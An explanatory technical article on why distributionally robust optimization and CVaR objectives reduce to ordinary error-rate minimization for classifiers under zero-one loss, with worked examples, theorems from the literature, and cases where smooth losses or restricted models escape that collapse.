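# Why worst-case and tail-risk training can reduce to ordinary training when errors count as zero or one, and how latent groups and ensembles avoid it

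## What are worst-case and tail-risk training meant to achieve?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) are objectives for training machine-learning models to perform well in their worst cases. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training data. DRO instead minimizes the highest expected loss over a set of possible test distributions, and CVaR minimizes the average loss over the fraction of examples on which the model does worst. Both ideas came to machine learning from operations research and finance. Researchers use them in the hope of getting models that work for minority classes and small demographic groups as well as for the bulk of the data. For classifiers, however, both objectives depend only on the error rate when each prediction counts simply as right or wrong.

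### Ordinary training and its two losses

Take n training examples, each an input x with a correct label y, and a model h that predicts labels from inputs. A loss function ℓ turns each prediction into a number, higher for worse predictions. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the textbook name for ordinary training, picks the model with the smallest average

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that ERM assumes the test and training distributions are identical. This assumption fails when the training sample is biased or when the world changes after data collection.

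In classification, the loss people care about is the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average is the error rate, e. Training on it directly is hard because a small change in the model's parameters usually flips no predictions, so the loss stays flat and provides no gradient to follow. When a prediction does flip, the loss jumps. Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Cross-entropy is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. With two classes, lowering the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the prediction wrong but raises cross-entropy only from 0.67 to 0.71.

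In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) allow any surrogate loss during training but always use the zero-one loss at test time, because they consider accuracy to be what matters there.

### What an average hides

An average weights each group by its size. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a classifier can be wrong about every member and still be 99% accurate. Zhai and colleagues say this matters for datasets with very unequal class sizes and for datasets of people in which some demographic groups are under-represented. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) adds finance, healthcare and safety-critical learning, where the concern is more the size of a loss than who bears it, because a few extreme losses can outweigh all the others.

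If the training data record which group each example belongs to, one can measure each group's loss and work on reducing the highest. These group labels are often missing. *DORO* (2021), a paper on the weaknesses of DRO in practice, explains that group membership can be hard to extract from the input and that it can be hard to list every feature that deserves protection. Without labels, a neglected group shows up in training only as a cluster of high losses, which DRO and CVaR both focus on.

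### DRO as a game

DRO replaces the single training distribution with a set U of distributions that the model might face at test time, called the uncertainty set. The learner solves

min over h of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where E_Q is the average under the distribution Q. Hu and colleagues describe this as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner puts forward a model. The adversary looks at the model's loss on each example and picks the Q in U with the highest expected loss. The learner, who foresees this, chooses the model that comes out best after the adversary's move. The adversary is a fiction, and nobody need be attacking anything. The use of imagining one is that a model's expected loss under every distribution in U can be no higher than its loss under the worst of them.

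The idea is older than its use in machine learning. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They place DRO between stochastic programming, which assumes one distribution is correct, and robust optimization, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome, sometimes too cautiously. The size of U determines where a problem falls between the two. DRO is the same as ERM if U contains only the training distribution, and the objective becomes the largest loss on any one training example if U contains every reweighting of the examples.

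A common choice lies in between: all reweightings within a fixed distance of the original data. Let the adversary multiply the weight of example i by rᵢ, so that it counts for rᵢ/n instead of 1/n, and write ℓᵢ for the loss on it. The adversary then maximizes

(1/n) Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ

subject to three conditions:

- rᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,
- (1/n) Σ rᵢ = 1,
- (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ) ≤ δ.

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The sum in the last condition is the f-divergence of the new distribution from the old one, and the reweightings that satisfy the conditions form an f-divergence ball of radius δ. The divergence is zero when every weight is 1 and grows as the weights move away from 1. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the Pearson χ² divergence.

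The adversary needs a large radius to shift the test population entirely to a small group. Suppose that a group makes up 10% of the training data. To make it the whole test population, the adversary gives each member r = 10 and everyone else r = 0. The Pearson divergence of this shift is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, and the KL divergence is log 10, about 2.3. Hu and colleagues used δ = 0.5 in their experiments, which lets the adversary raise a 10% group to about 50% of the population under KL and to about 31% under Pearson. The same radius can mean different things in different papers. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) puts a factor of one half in front of (t − 1)², so its radius of 0.25 describes the same ball as a Pearson radius of 0.5 here.

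The adversary in this game can only reweight the training distribution, so it can make a rare kind of example common but cannot add an input that has no probability under that distribution. Protecting against altered inputs, such as images with small malicious changes, requires a different uncertainty set, usually one built from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between inputs.

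### CVaR in three equivalent forms

CVaR began as a measure of financial risk. Banks had long relied on value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, object that this threshold doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. CVaR at level α does, by averaging the losses over the worst fraction α of cases.

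With n examples, CVaR is the average of the αn highest losses when αn is a whole number. If αn is not whole, the example at the boundary counts in part. With ten examples and α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half examples, so the two highest losses count in full and the third counts half. Rockafellar and Uryasev say that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the threshold, which matters whenever many examples have the same loss.

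CVaR is also the largest value of Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ that an adversary can reach by choosing weights wᵢ that add up to 1, with no weight above 1/(αn). The adversary does this by putting the full permitted weight on the example with the highest loss, then on the next highest, until the weight runs out. That happens after αn examples, each with weight 1/(αn), so the weighted sum is their average loss. CVaR is therefore DRO with a cap on each example's weight. It is a form of f-divergence DRO if f(r) is allowed to be zero for every r up to 1/α and infinite beyond.

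For training, a minimum is more convenient. Write L for the loss on a random example and (a)+ for a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR at level α = min over θ of { θ + E[(L − θ)+] / α }.

Raising θ by a tiny step increases the first term by that step and decreases the second by the step times the share of examples with losses above θ, divided by α. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of the losses lie above θ, and rises once fewer do. Its minimum is at the threshold of the worst fraction α, where θ plus that fraction's average excess over θ equals the tail average. As Levy and colleagues note, one can minimize over θ and the model's parameters together. The objective is then an average over examples, so the usual stochastic gradient methods apply.

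Here α is the size of the tail, as in Mulumudi and colleagues. Rockafellar and Uryasev instead use α for the confidence level, so their α = 0.95 leaves a tail of 0.05. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) writes the confidence level as β and divides by 1 − β. In the notation used here, "95% CVaR" means α = 0.05.

CVaR can bound a small group's loss because of the cap on weights. A test population made up of a single group with share p gives each member a weight of 1/(pn). If p is at least α, that weight is within the cap, so the adversary could have chosen this population, and the group's average loss cannot exceed CVaR. *DORO* sets the level to the share of the smallest group in the data and states that CVaR is then an upper bound on the loss of the worst-off group. The bound holds for every group whose share is at least the chosen level, including groups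 that nobody recorded.

### A case in which the objectives work

Suppose two models forecast delivery times for ten parcels, and the loss is the size of the error in days. Model A is off by 0.1 days on nine parcels and by 2.1 days on the tenth. Model B is off by 0.3 days on eight parcels and by 0.6 days on the other two.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
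| DRO, Pearson ball, δ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

ERM selects A. CVaR at level 0.2 averages the worst two parcels of each model, which gives (2.1 + 0.1)/2 = 1.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so it selects B. The minimum formula also gives 1.1 for A, since the best θ is 0.1 and 0.1 + (2.0/10)/0.2 = 1.1. For the bottom row, the worst case over a Pearson ball equals the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the losses, as long as no weight turns negative. The standard deviation is 0.6 for A and 0.12 for B. Both robust objectives select B, which has a slightly worse average but spares one customer a two-day error.

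Whether the exchange is wise depends on why the tenth loss is large. If somebody typed in the wrong delivery date, B has given up accuracy on most parcels without any benefit, and neither objective distinguishes hard cases from bad records. *DORO* tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Training with CVaR and with χ² DRO gave lower and less stable accuracy than ERM, both on average and for the worst-off demographic group. Both methods recovered after the experimenters removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest losses, out of 5,049. The recovery alone is weak evidence that errors were to blame, because the removed examples may have included hard but genuine cases. Stronger evidence came when the experimenters randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which made ERM slightly worse and the two robust methods much worse.

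### Two classifiers and a hundred people

Unlike the parcel losses, which could take any value, a classifier's error on each person is either zero or one. To compare objectives on such errors, we use an example with 100 people, 90 in a majority and 10 in a minority. Classifier F is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Classifier G makes some mistakes in both groups.

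| | Errors in the majority (90) | Errors in the minority (10) | Error rate e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier F | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Classifier G | 9 | 3 | 12% |

F has the lower error rate, so ERM with the zero-one loss selects it. Anyone concerned for the minority would prefer G, which lowers the minority's error from 100% to 30% but makes nine mistakes among the ninety others. Like the choice between the two parcel models, this one weighs a slightly worse average against a large gain for those who fare worst, which suggests that DRO and CVaR should select G. But every loss in this table is 0 or 1, and neither objective uses any information about who belongs to the minority.

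## Why do these objectives choose the same classifier as ordinary training?

When a correct prediction counts as 0 and an error as 1, classifier F's losses over the 100 people are 10 ones and 90 zeros, and G's are 12 ones and 88 zeros. DRO and CVaR depend only on these losses. Which person has which loss doesn't matter, because the limits on the adversary's weights are the same for everyone. The number of ones, and therefore the error rate e, determines the value of both objectives.

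If a classifier has error rate e, its zero-one loss on a random example is a Bernoulli variable that equals 1 with probability e and 0 otherwise. The error rate therefore determines the whole loss distribution, including its variance, e(1 − e). Two classifiers with the same error rate have the same loss distribution, even if one spreads its mistakes evenly and the other makes them all in one small group.

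### Why the fewest errors win

DRO and CVaR never fall as the error rate e rises, which isn't true of every objective that depends only on e. The adversary's weights are never negative, so raising the loss on any example never lowers the weighted sum.

Suppose a classifier G′ makes all ten of F's mistakes and two more in the majority. It makes 12 mistakes, as many as G, so each objective has the same value for G′ as for G. G′ does at least as badly as F on every person, so its value can't be lower than F's, and therefore neither can G's.

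The same argument works for any two classifiers. We can replace the one with more errors by an imaginary classifier that has the same number of errors but repeats all the other's mistakes and adds some of its own. The imaginary classifier need not be trainable, because the argument uses only its losses. So when the loss is zero-one, any objective that depends only on the distribution of losses, and never falls when losses rise, is a non-decreasing function of e. The collapse follows, because a classifier with the fewest errors minimizes any such objective. G makes seven fewer mistakes in the minority than F, but this does not improve its objective values, which would be the same if all 12 of its mistakes were on other examples.

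### The values as formulas

For CVaR, no example can have a weight above 1/(αn). A classifier with error rate e makes en mistakes, so the adversary can put a total weight of at most en/(αn) = e/α on them. The total also can't exceed 1. Each mistake has loss 1 and correct predictions add nothing, so

CVaR at level α = min(1, e/α).

Writing CVaR as a minimum over θ gives the same answer. For θ between 0 and 1, the quantity to minimize is θ + e(1 − θ)/α, a straight line from e/α at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1. Values of θ outside this range do no better, so the minimum is the smaller of e/α and 1.

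With an f-divergence ball, the adversary could give every example a different weight, but it needs only one weight for wrong predictions and one for right predictions. To show this, Hu and colleagues start with any permitted weights, replace those on the wrong predictions with their average, and do the same for the right predictions. The weighted error stays the same and the weights still average 1. Because f is convex, the divergence can't increase, so the new weights are also permitted.

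Now let q be the error rate in the population that the adversary creates. Raising the share of errors from e to q takes a weight of q/e on each wrong prediction and (1 − q)/(1 − e) on each right one. The divergence is then

e f(q/e) + (1 − e) f((1 − q)/(1 − e)),

and the value of DRO is the largest q, up to 1, that keeps this sum at or below δ. With the Pearson choice f(t) = (t − 1)², the sum simplifies to (q − e)²/(e(1 − e)). Setting it equal to δ gives

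Pearson DRO = e + √(δe(1 − e)).

A zero-one loss with error rate e has standard deviation √(e(1 − e)), so this is the same rule used for the parcels, average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation. It holds as long as the weight on the correct predictions is not negative, which is true for e up to 1/(1 + δ). For larger e, the value is 1.

With KL, the sum becomes

kl(q‖e) = q log(q/e) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − e)),

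the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and e. KL DRO is the largest q with kl(q‖e) ≤ δ. There is no simple formula for this q, but a computer can find it by bisection, because kl(q‖e) grows steadily as q moves up from e.

| | Classifier F | Classifier G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate e | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Error rate in the minority | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
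| Pearson DRO, δ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.350 |
| KL DRO, δ = 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson DRO, δ = 9 | 1 | 1 |

Counting confirms the CVaR values at α = 0.2. The worst 20 people for F are the 10 it misclassifies and 10 it classifies correctly, an error rate of 50%. For G, they are the 12 it misclassifies and 8 others, an error rate of 60%. At this level, and at a radius of 0.5 under either divergence, the objectives select F, which misclassifies everyone in the minority.

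The worst-case test population for G consists largely of nine people from the majority and three from the minority who have nothing in common except that G misclassifies them. The adversary would choose a different population for F, because under zero-one loss it always starts with the mistakes of the classifier being judged. The minority, by contrast, is the same ten people for every classifier.

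### What the theorems say

Hu and colleagues proved the result for DRO in 2018. Their Theorem 1 assumes the zero-one loss and an f-divergence ball with radius δ > 0. It compares any two settings of a model's parameters:

- If the first classifier's DRO value is below 1, it is lower than the second's exactly when the first classifier's error rate is lower than the second's.
- If the first classifier's DRO value is 1, then every classifier with an equal or higher error rate also has the value 1.

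The theorem covers two or more classes and any kind of model. It holds for the true distribution and for averages over a finite sample, so a larger dataset would not avoid the problem.

The first of these statements is stronger than the argument with G′, which did not rule out a tie between two classifiers with different error rates. To rule out ties below 1, suppose the first classifier has error rate e₁, which the adversary can raise to at most q₁, where q₁ is below 1. Let the second have a higher error rate e₂. If e₂ is at least q₁, the adversary needs at most a slight increase to exceed q₁. If e₂ is below q₁, it is closer to q₁ than e₁ is, so reaching q₁ takes less divergence and the adversary can use the rest to go further. In both cases the second classifier has the higher value.

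Zhai and colleagues extended the result to CVaR in 2021. They note that CVaR is a limit of DRO objectives built on the Rényi family of divergences, but their proof uses the simpler argument based on min(1, e/α). Their Proposition 1 assumes that every available classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same label to the same input. Under this assumption, a classifier that minimizes the average zero-one loss also minimizes CVaR at every level α. If the lowest available error rate is below α, the two objectives have the same minimizers.

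The printed proof has a small mistake. When the lowest error rate is below α, it gives CVaR as e/α for every classifier, but this is true only for classifiers with error rates up to α. The rest have a CVaR of 1, which is above the minimum, so they can't be minimizers and the proposition still holds.

Hu and colleagues call their result too pessimistic for a method meant to deal with changed distributions. It can also be read more favourably, as showing that ordinary training on the zero-one loss already gives the best worst-case guarantee available. At α = 0.2, F is guaranteed an error rate of at most 50% in any group that makes up at least a fifth of the people, while the limit for G is 60%. Both guarantees are correct, but neither covers the minority, which is only a tenth of the people. Covering it would require an α of 0.1 or less.

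### When every classifier gets the maximum value

At α = 0.1, CVaR covers every group of ten or more, including the minority. But F makes ten mistakes and G makes twelve, so the adversary can fill either classifier's worst tenth entirely with mistakes. Both have a CVaR of 1, as would a classifier that was wrong about all 100 people.

This is saturation. Under collapse the objective still ranks classifiers by error rate, but under saturation it gives them all the same value. If F has the lowest error rate available, every classifier minimizes CVaR at α = 0.1, and a training procedure that stops at any minimizer could return G or something far worse. A CVaR minimizer can therefore make more errors than the ERM solution. If the procedure did return G, that would be because of its starting point or tie-breaking rule, not CVaR. As α falls, CVaR stops selecting F, but it doesn't favor G over F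 at any level.

DRO behaves in the same way. At a Pearson radius of 9, which lets a 10% group become the whole test population, DRO reaches 1 when e is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. With the KL ball that allows the same shift, it also reaches 1 at e = 0.1. The threshold equals the group's share for every f-divergence, because the divergence of shifting the whole population onto a set of examples depends only on the set's share of the data, whether the set is a minority group or a classifier's mistakes. DRO with a ball large enough to make a group of share p the entire population therefore equals 1 for every classifier with an error rate of p or more.

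*Contextures* (2025), a work on representation learning, proves that CVaR's bound on the loss of the worst-off group also holds for χ² DRO with a suitable radius. With zero-one loss, this bound adds little information to the error rate. If a classifier is wrong about 1% of people and all its mistakes fall in a group that makes up 10% of them, it is wrong about a tenth of that group. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives the same figure, 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. For F and G the bound is 1, which is exactly right for F but far too high for G, whose minority error is 0.3. The bound is informative only when the overall error rate is below the share of the group one wants to protect, and even then the way to lower it is to make fewer mistakes overall.

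### Other objectives that collapse

In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) checked many alternatives to CVaR and DRO as measures of risk and found that nearly all of them also choose the same classifier as ordinary training.

The simplest idea is to transform the loss before averaging it, for example by squaring it or taking an exponential to make large losses count for more. If g is the transformation, the new average is

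g(0) + e(g(1) − g(0)),

which is a straight line in e. Its minimizers are the classifiers with the fewest errors if g(1) is larger than g(0), and those with the most errors if it is smaller. The shape of g between 0 and 1 makes no difference, because no loss falls there.

Quantiles, such as value-at-risk, carry even less information. The 90% quantile of the zero-one loss is 0 if the error rate is at most 10% and 1 if it is higher. It is 0 for both F and a perfect classifier, and 1 for G. A classifier with the fewest errors always minimizes this quantile, but many others usually do too.

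Holland then treats a large family called optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

min over θ of { θ + E[ρ(L − θ)] }

for a convex function ρ that never decreases, with some conditions on its slope and value at zero. CVaR belongs to this family, with ρ(u) equal to u/α for positive u and 0 otherwise. For a zero-one loss and a fixed θ, the expression in braces is

θ + ρ(−θ) + e(ρ(1 − θ) − ρ(−θ)).

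This is also a straight line in e, and its slope is not negative because ρ never decreases. The curve formed by taking the lowest such line at each e therefore never falls either, which proves the collapse for the whole family. The proof doesn't use the convexity of ρ, so it also covers some objectives outside the family.

If ρ is strictly increasing, the minimizers are exactly the classifiers with the fewest errors, and the objective never saturates. Tilted risk is an example. It is the logarithm of the average of exp(γL), divided by γ, and a larger γ puts more emphasis on high losses. For zero-one loss it equals

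log(1 + e(exp(γ) − 1))/γ.

With γ = 5, this is about 0.55 for F and 0.59 for G. Increasing γ changes these values but cannot reverse their order.

Similar arguments cover Cressie-Read DRO, which uses a family of f-divergences that includes χ², and a class of criteria based on Orlicz regret, designed for finer control over how much the tail counts. For the Orlicz class, a classifier with the fewest errors is always among the minimizers. Holland states that the minimizers are always exactly the classifiers with the fewest errors, which is slightly too strong. DRO over a Pearson ball can be written in this form, and it saturates when e reaches 1/(1 + δ), after which classifiers with different error rates tie.

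All these objectives, apart from a transformed loss with g(1) below g(0), never fall when losses rise. The variantile is an objective without this property. It generalizes the variance by giving different weights to losses above and below a central value, with a parameter τ between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. For zero-one loss, Holland's formula simplifies to

2τ(1 − τ)e(1 − e) / ((1 − τ)(1 − e) + τe).

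At τ = 1/2 this is the ordinary variance, e(1 − e). For every τ it is zero at e = 0 and e = 1, with a single hump in between. The minimum over any set of classifiers is therefore at either the lowest or the highest available error rate. F has a lower variance than G, 0.090 against 0.106. A classifier that is wrong about 95 people would have a lower variance than both, 0.0475, because nearly all its losses are the same.

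So dropping the requirement that the objective never falls when losses rise doesn't help the minority. The variantile still depends only on the error rate e. Like any function of e, it can favour some error rates over others, but it can't favour one classifier over another with the same error rate because of which examples they get wrong.

### Choosing hyperparameters by a robust score

The collapse also affects model selection, even when the models were trained on a loss other than the zero-one loss. Practitioners usually train several versions of a model with different hyperparameters, such as the strength of regularization, and keep the version that does best on held-out validation data. Hu and colleagues point out that selecting for robustness by comparing the versions' CVaR or DRO values with the zero-one loss amounts to choosing the version with the lowest error rate. Hu and colleagues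 left the DRO score out of their main results because it would have ranked the models the same way as the error rate.

If three versions of a classifier have validation error rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, their CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. These scores are the error rates multiplied by five, so they add no new information about the tail. On a harder task where every version is wrong at least 30% of the time, all the scores are 1, so CVaR can't be used to choose between them.

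Choosing a robust method's settings by accuracy can turn it back into ordinary training. In one experiment, Holland trained neural networks on four image datasets, applying CVaR, DRO and tilted risk to the cross-entropy loss. Each method had ten candidate settings, one of which made it identical to ordinary training, and Holland kept the setting with the highest validation accuracy. This was the ordinary-training setting in all five trials on all four datasets for tilted risk, and in all five trials on two of the four for DRO.

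CVaR was an exception. Its chosen tails averaged between 54% and 86% of the data, depending on the dataset. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because test accuracy was almost the same for every method. Choosing by zero-one CVaR or DRO instead of accuracy would have selected the same settings, as long as the score did not saturate. A team that trains a model to protect its worst-off users and then picks the final version by such a score can therefore end up with ordinary training, or close to it. To find out whether a method helps a minority, the team has to measure something that doesn't depend only on the overall error rate, such as the error rate in each group.

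### What the proof needs

The collapse depends on three conditions. One is that the adversary can reweight every example freely. The argument with G′ works because moving G's mistakes to other people leaves the objective unchanged, which is true only if the same weighting rules apply to every example. Hu and colleagues trace all their negative results to this freedom and to the use of the zero-one loss at test time. If the adversary could change only the shares of the majority and the minority, it could not gather G's twelve mistakes into one population, and G's lower error in the minority would count in its favour. The theorem also does not cover uncertainty sets that are not reweighting balls. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025), for example, uses a set of simple base classifiers to define its uncertainty set.

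The classifier must also always give the same answer to the same input. If it picks one of several models at random for each prediction, its expected loss on a person can be a fraction such as 0.2 or 0.5, and its error rate no longer determines how these losses are distributed across people.

The last condition, that the loss takes only two values, is sufficient for the collapse but not always necessary. Mulumudi and colleagues show that CVaR equals the average loss divided by α whenever losses are non-negative and at least a fraction 1 − α of them are zero, however large the others are. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 5 for a member of the minority and 1 for anyone else. The average loss is then 0.50 for F and 0.24 for G, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.5 for F and 1.2 for G. Both objectives now choose G, so the change is due to the unequal losses, not to CVaR.

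With a smooth loss, hardly any example has a loss of exactly zero, and CVaR can lead to a different model than ordinary training does. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives an example with two labels, where the likelier label has probability 0.8. The forecast that minimizes average cross-entropy is 0.8. Counting only the part of the loss above 0.5, as the CVaR formula does when θ is 0.5, lowers the best forecast to about 0.61. Both forecasts give the same label the higher probability, so they have the same zero-one loss.

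## Does training on a smooth loss avoid the collapse?

A smooth loss penalizes a confident mistake more than a less confident one, while the zero-one loss penalizes both equally. The error rate therefore no longer determines the whole loss distribution, so CVaR and DRO can rank classifiers differently from ordinary training. Whether the predicted labels also differ depends mostly on how flexible the model is.

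The difference appears when F and G output probabilities. Suppose F gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the people it classifies correctly and 0.1 on the others, while G gives it 0.9 and 0.25.

| | Classifier F | Classifier G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 10% | 12% |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.239 | 0.259 |
| CVaR of cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 1.156 | 0.874 |

ERM selects F and CVaR selects G, so the smooth loss avoids the collapse here. But CVaR selects G because G's mistakes are less confident, regardless of whom they affect. If F gave the correct label a probability of 0.25 on its mistakes and G gave it 0.1, CVaR would be 0.70 for F and 1.42 for G, and it would select F, which misclassifies the whole minority. If both classifiers always gave the correct label 0.9 when right and 0.1 when wrong, the loss would take only two values and the zero-one argument would apply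 again.

### Two kinds of collapse

With two labels, written +1 and −1, a model usually produces a score s(x). The sign of the score is the predicted label and its size is the model's confidence. The product y·s(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss,

log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))),

is the cross-entropy for two labels after converting the score to a probability. At a score of zero, which means a probability of 0.5, it equals log 2, about 0.693.

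Holland distinguishes two ways in which a criterion applied to such a loss can collapse:

- Every classifier with the lowest error rate also minimizes the criterion. One can then optimize the criterion without giving up accuracy, though other minimizers may exist.
- Every minimizer of the criterion has the lowest error rate. Successful training then can't end anywhere else.

The zero-one results for CVaR and DRO are of the first kind, and saturation is the extreme case in which every classifier is a minimizer. Designers of surrogate losses want the second kind for ordinary training. It is a drawback in a criterion meant to protect a minority, because minimizing the criterion can then never trade accuracy for another goal. Holland mentions fairness and privacy as goals that can require such a trade.

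### Models that can represent any decision rule

The Bayes classifier predicts the most probable label for every input. It has the lowest possible error rate, although it still makes mistakes where the input leaves the label uncertain. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if minimizing its average, with a model that can represent any function, gives the same decisions as the Bayes classifier. For example, if the label +1 has probability 0.8 for some input, the score with the lowest average logistic loss is log 4, about 1.39. This score is positive, so the model predicts +1, as the Bayes classifier does. A convex loss that depends only on the margin is calibrated if its slope is negative at a margin of zero, as it is for the logistic, exponential and hinge losses.

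Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues extends this property from ERM to DRO over an f-divergence ball. It assumes an unrestricted model, access to the true distribution, a differentiable f, and a calibrated loss that depends only on the margin or, with more than two classes, treats all classes alike. Under these assumptions, every DRO solution makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier on every input that has positive probability under the worst-case distribution. Solutions may differ on other inputs, but at least one agrees with the Bayes classifier on the whole training distribution.

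Under the logistic loss, an unrestricted model gains nothing in DRO by predicting a label other than the Bayes label. Take an input for which +1 has probability 0.8, and suppose the model gives it a score of −1. The loss is then 1.31 with probability 0.8 and 0.31 with probability 0.2. Changing the score to +1 swaps these probabilities, so the higher loss now occurs with the rarer label. This change cannot worsen any objective that depends only on the loss distribution and never falls when losses rise. An unrestricted model can flip the sign of its score at every input where its label differs from the Bayes label, without changing its scores elsewhere. The argument also applies to CVaR and tilted risk, as the one with G′ did for the zero-one loss.

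Holland's Proposition 10 proves the second kind of collapse for some of these criteria, the optimized certainty equivalents, which minimize θ + E[ρ(L − θ)] over θ. It assumes that ρ is differentiable and strictly increasing, that the loss is a convex, non-negative function of the margin with a negative slope at zero, and that the model is again unrestricted. Under these assumptions, every model that minimizes the criterion has the lowest possible error rate. Because the logistic loss may have no minimizer when scores can grow without bound, Holland also proves that if the criterion values of a sequence of models approach the lowest possible value, their error rates approach the lowest possible rate.

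This result follows from the formula for the criterion. For a fixed θ, training minimizes the average of a transformed loss, ρ(L − θ). The slope of this transformed loss at a margin of zero is the original slope multiplied by the slope of ρ. If ρ is convex and strictly increasing, its slope is positive everywhere, so the product stays negative and the transformed loss is still calibrated. Tilted risk has such a ρ for every γ > 0. So if a team uses tilted risk with a very flexible model to protect some group by giving up accuracy, the effect should fade as data and model size grow. Holland leaves losses for more than two classes to future work.

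### Why CVaR is an exception, and how large a one

For CVaR, ρ is flat below zero, so losses under the threshold θ do not count. Holland therefore excludes CVaR from Proposition 10 and notes that minimizing CVaR can produce a higher error rate than necessary.

With the logistic loss and an unrestricted model, the exception is narrow. A score of zero has a loss of log 2 under either label, so a model that gives every input a score of zero has a CVaR of log 2, and the best CVaR is at most that. CVaR is never below its threshold θ, so the best θ is also at most log 2. If θ is below log 2, the transformed loss has a negative slope at a margin of zero, and every minimizer makes the Bayes classifier's decisions. The only other case is θ = log 2, where the model minimizes CVaR by giving a score of exactly zero to every input whose label is uncertain, and its labels for those inputs depend on how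 it breaks ties.

This happens when α is less than twice the Bayes classifier's error rate. Suppose that this rate is 10%, so that a tenth of the examples have the less likely label for their input. These examples and an equal number with the same inputs but the more likely label make up a fifth of the data. In this fifth, both labels are equally common for every input, so no model can have an average loss below log 2 on it. For any α up to 0.2, CVaR is at least as high as this average loss. A model that answers 0.5 for everyone has a loss of log 2 on every example, so it is optimal. The zero-one CVaR of the Bayes classifier reaches its maximum only when α is 0.1 or less, so the smooth loss makes CVaR useless for classification at a larger α than the zero-one loss does.

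At higher α, CVaR changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted labels. If every input has label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the forecast that minimizes the CVaR of cross-entropy gives the more likely label a probability of 1 − 0.2/α when α is above 0.4. That probability is 0.8 at α = 1 and about 0.61 at α = 0.51. It reaches 0.5 at α = 0.4 and stays there for smaller α.

A strictly proper loss is one whose average only the true probabilities minimize. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* proves that if only the part of such a loss above a given threshold counts, and some labels but not all have losses above the threshold, the true probabilities no longer minimize the average, even locally. The proof assumes that every label has positive probability and that no loss lies exactly on the threshold. It also treats the threshold as given, although in CVaR training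 the threshold depends on the forecasts for all inputs.

The result is about probabilities, so it doesn't contradict the collapse of the labels. It matters to people who act on the probabilities. A doctor who orders a test whenever the risk of an illness exceeds 0.3 would order it if the model reported 0.39 instead of the true 0.2. The paper uses CVaR to get this added caution, but a reported 0.39 then no longer means that 39 out of 100 such patients are ill.

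### Limited models can escape and do worse

The swap requires a model that can change its score for one input without affecting the others. A linear model can't do this, and neither can any model with few parameters relative to the variety of inputs. Holland uses three points in a plane to show that both kinds of collapse can then fail to occur. The parameter a sets how far out the farthest point lies, and p is the combined probability of the two nearer points. The table uses a = 2 and p = 0.9. The model can choose between only two scorers: s₁, which subtracts the first coordinate from the second, and s₂, which does the reverse.

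| Point | Probability | Correct label | Score and logistic loss of s₁ | Score and logistic loss of s₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, 1) | 0.45 | +1 | 2, loss 0.127 | −2, loss 2.127 |
| (1, −1) | 0.45 | −1 | −2, loss 0.127 | 2, loss 2.127 |
| (2, −2) | 0.10 | +1 | −4, loss 4.018 | 4, loss 0.018 |

The first scorer is wrong 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Their average losses are 0.516 and 1.916, so ERM selects the first. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases, which is 4.018 for the first scorer and 2.127 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second scorer despite its 90% error rate. At α = 0.2 the values are 2.07 and 2.13, so CVaR selects the first scorer, as ERM does.

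Holland makes this point with the maximum loss and with tilted risk when γ is large enough. At γ = 1, the first scorer has the lower tilted risk (1.88 versus 2.03), but at γ = 2 the second does (2.08 versus 2.87). Tilted risk can avoid the collapse even though its ρ is strictly increasing, because Proposition 10 applies only to an unrestricted model.

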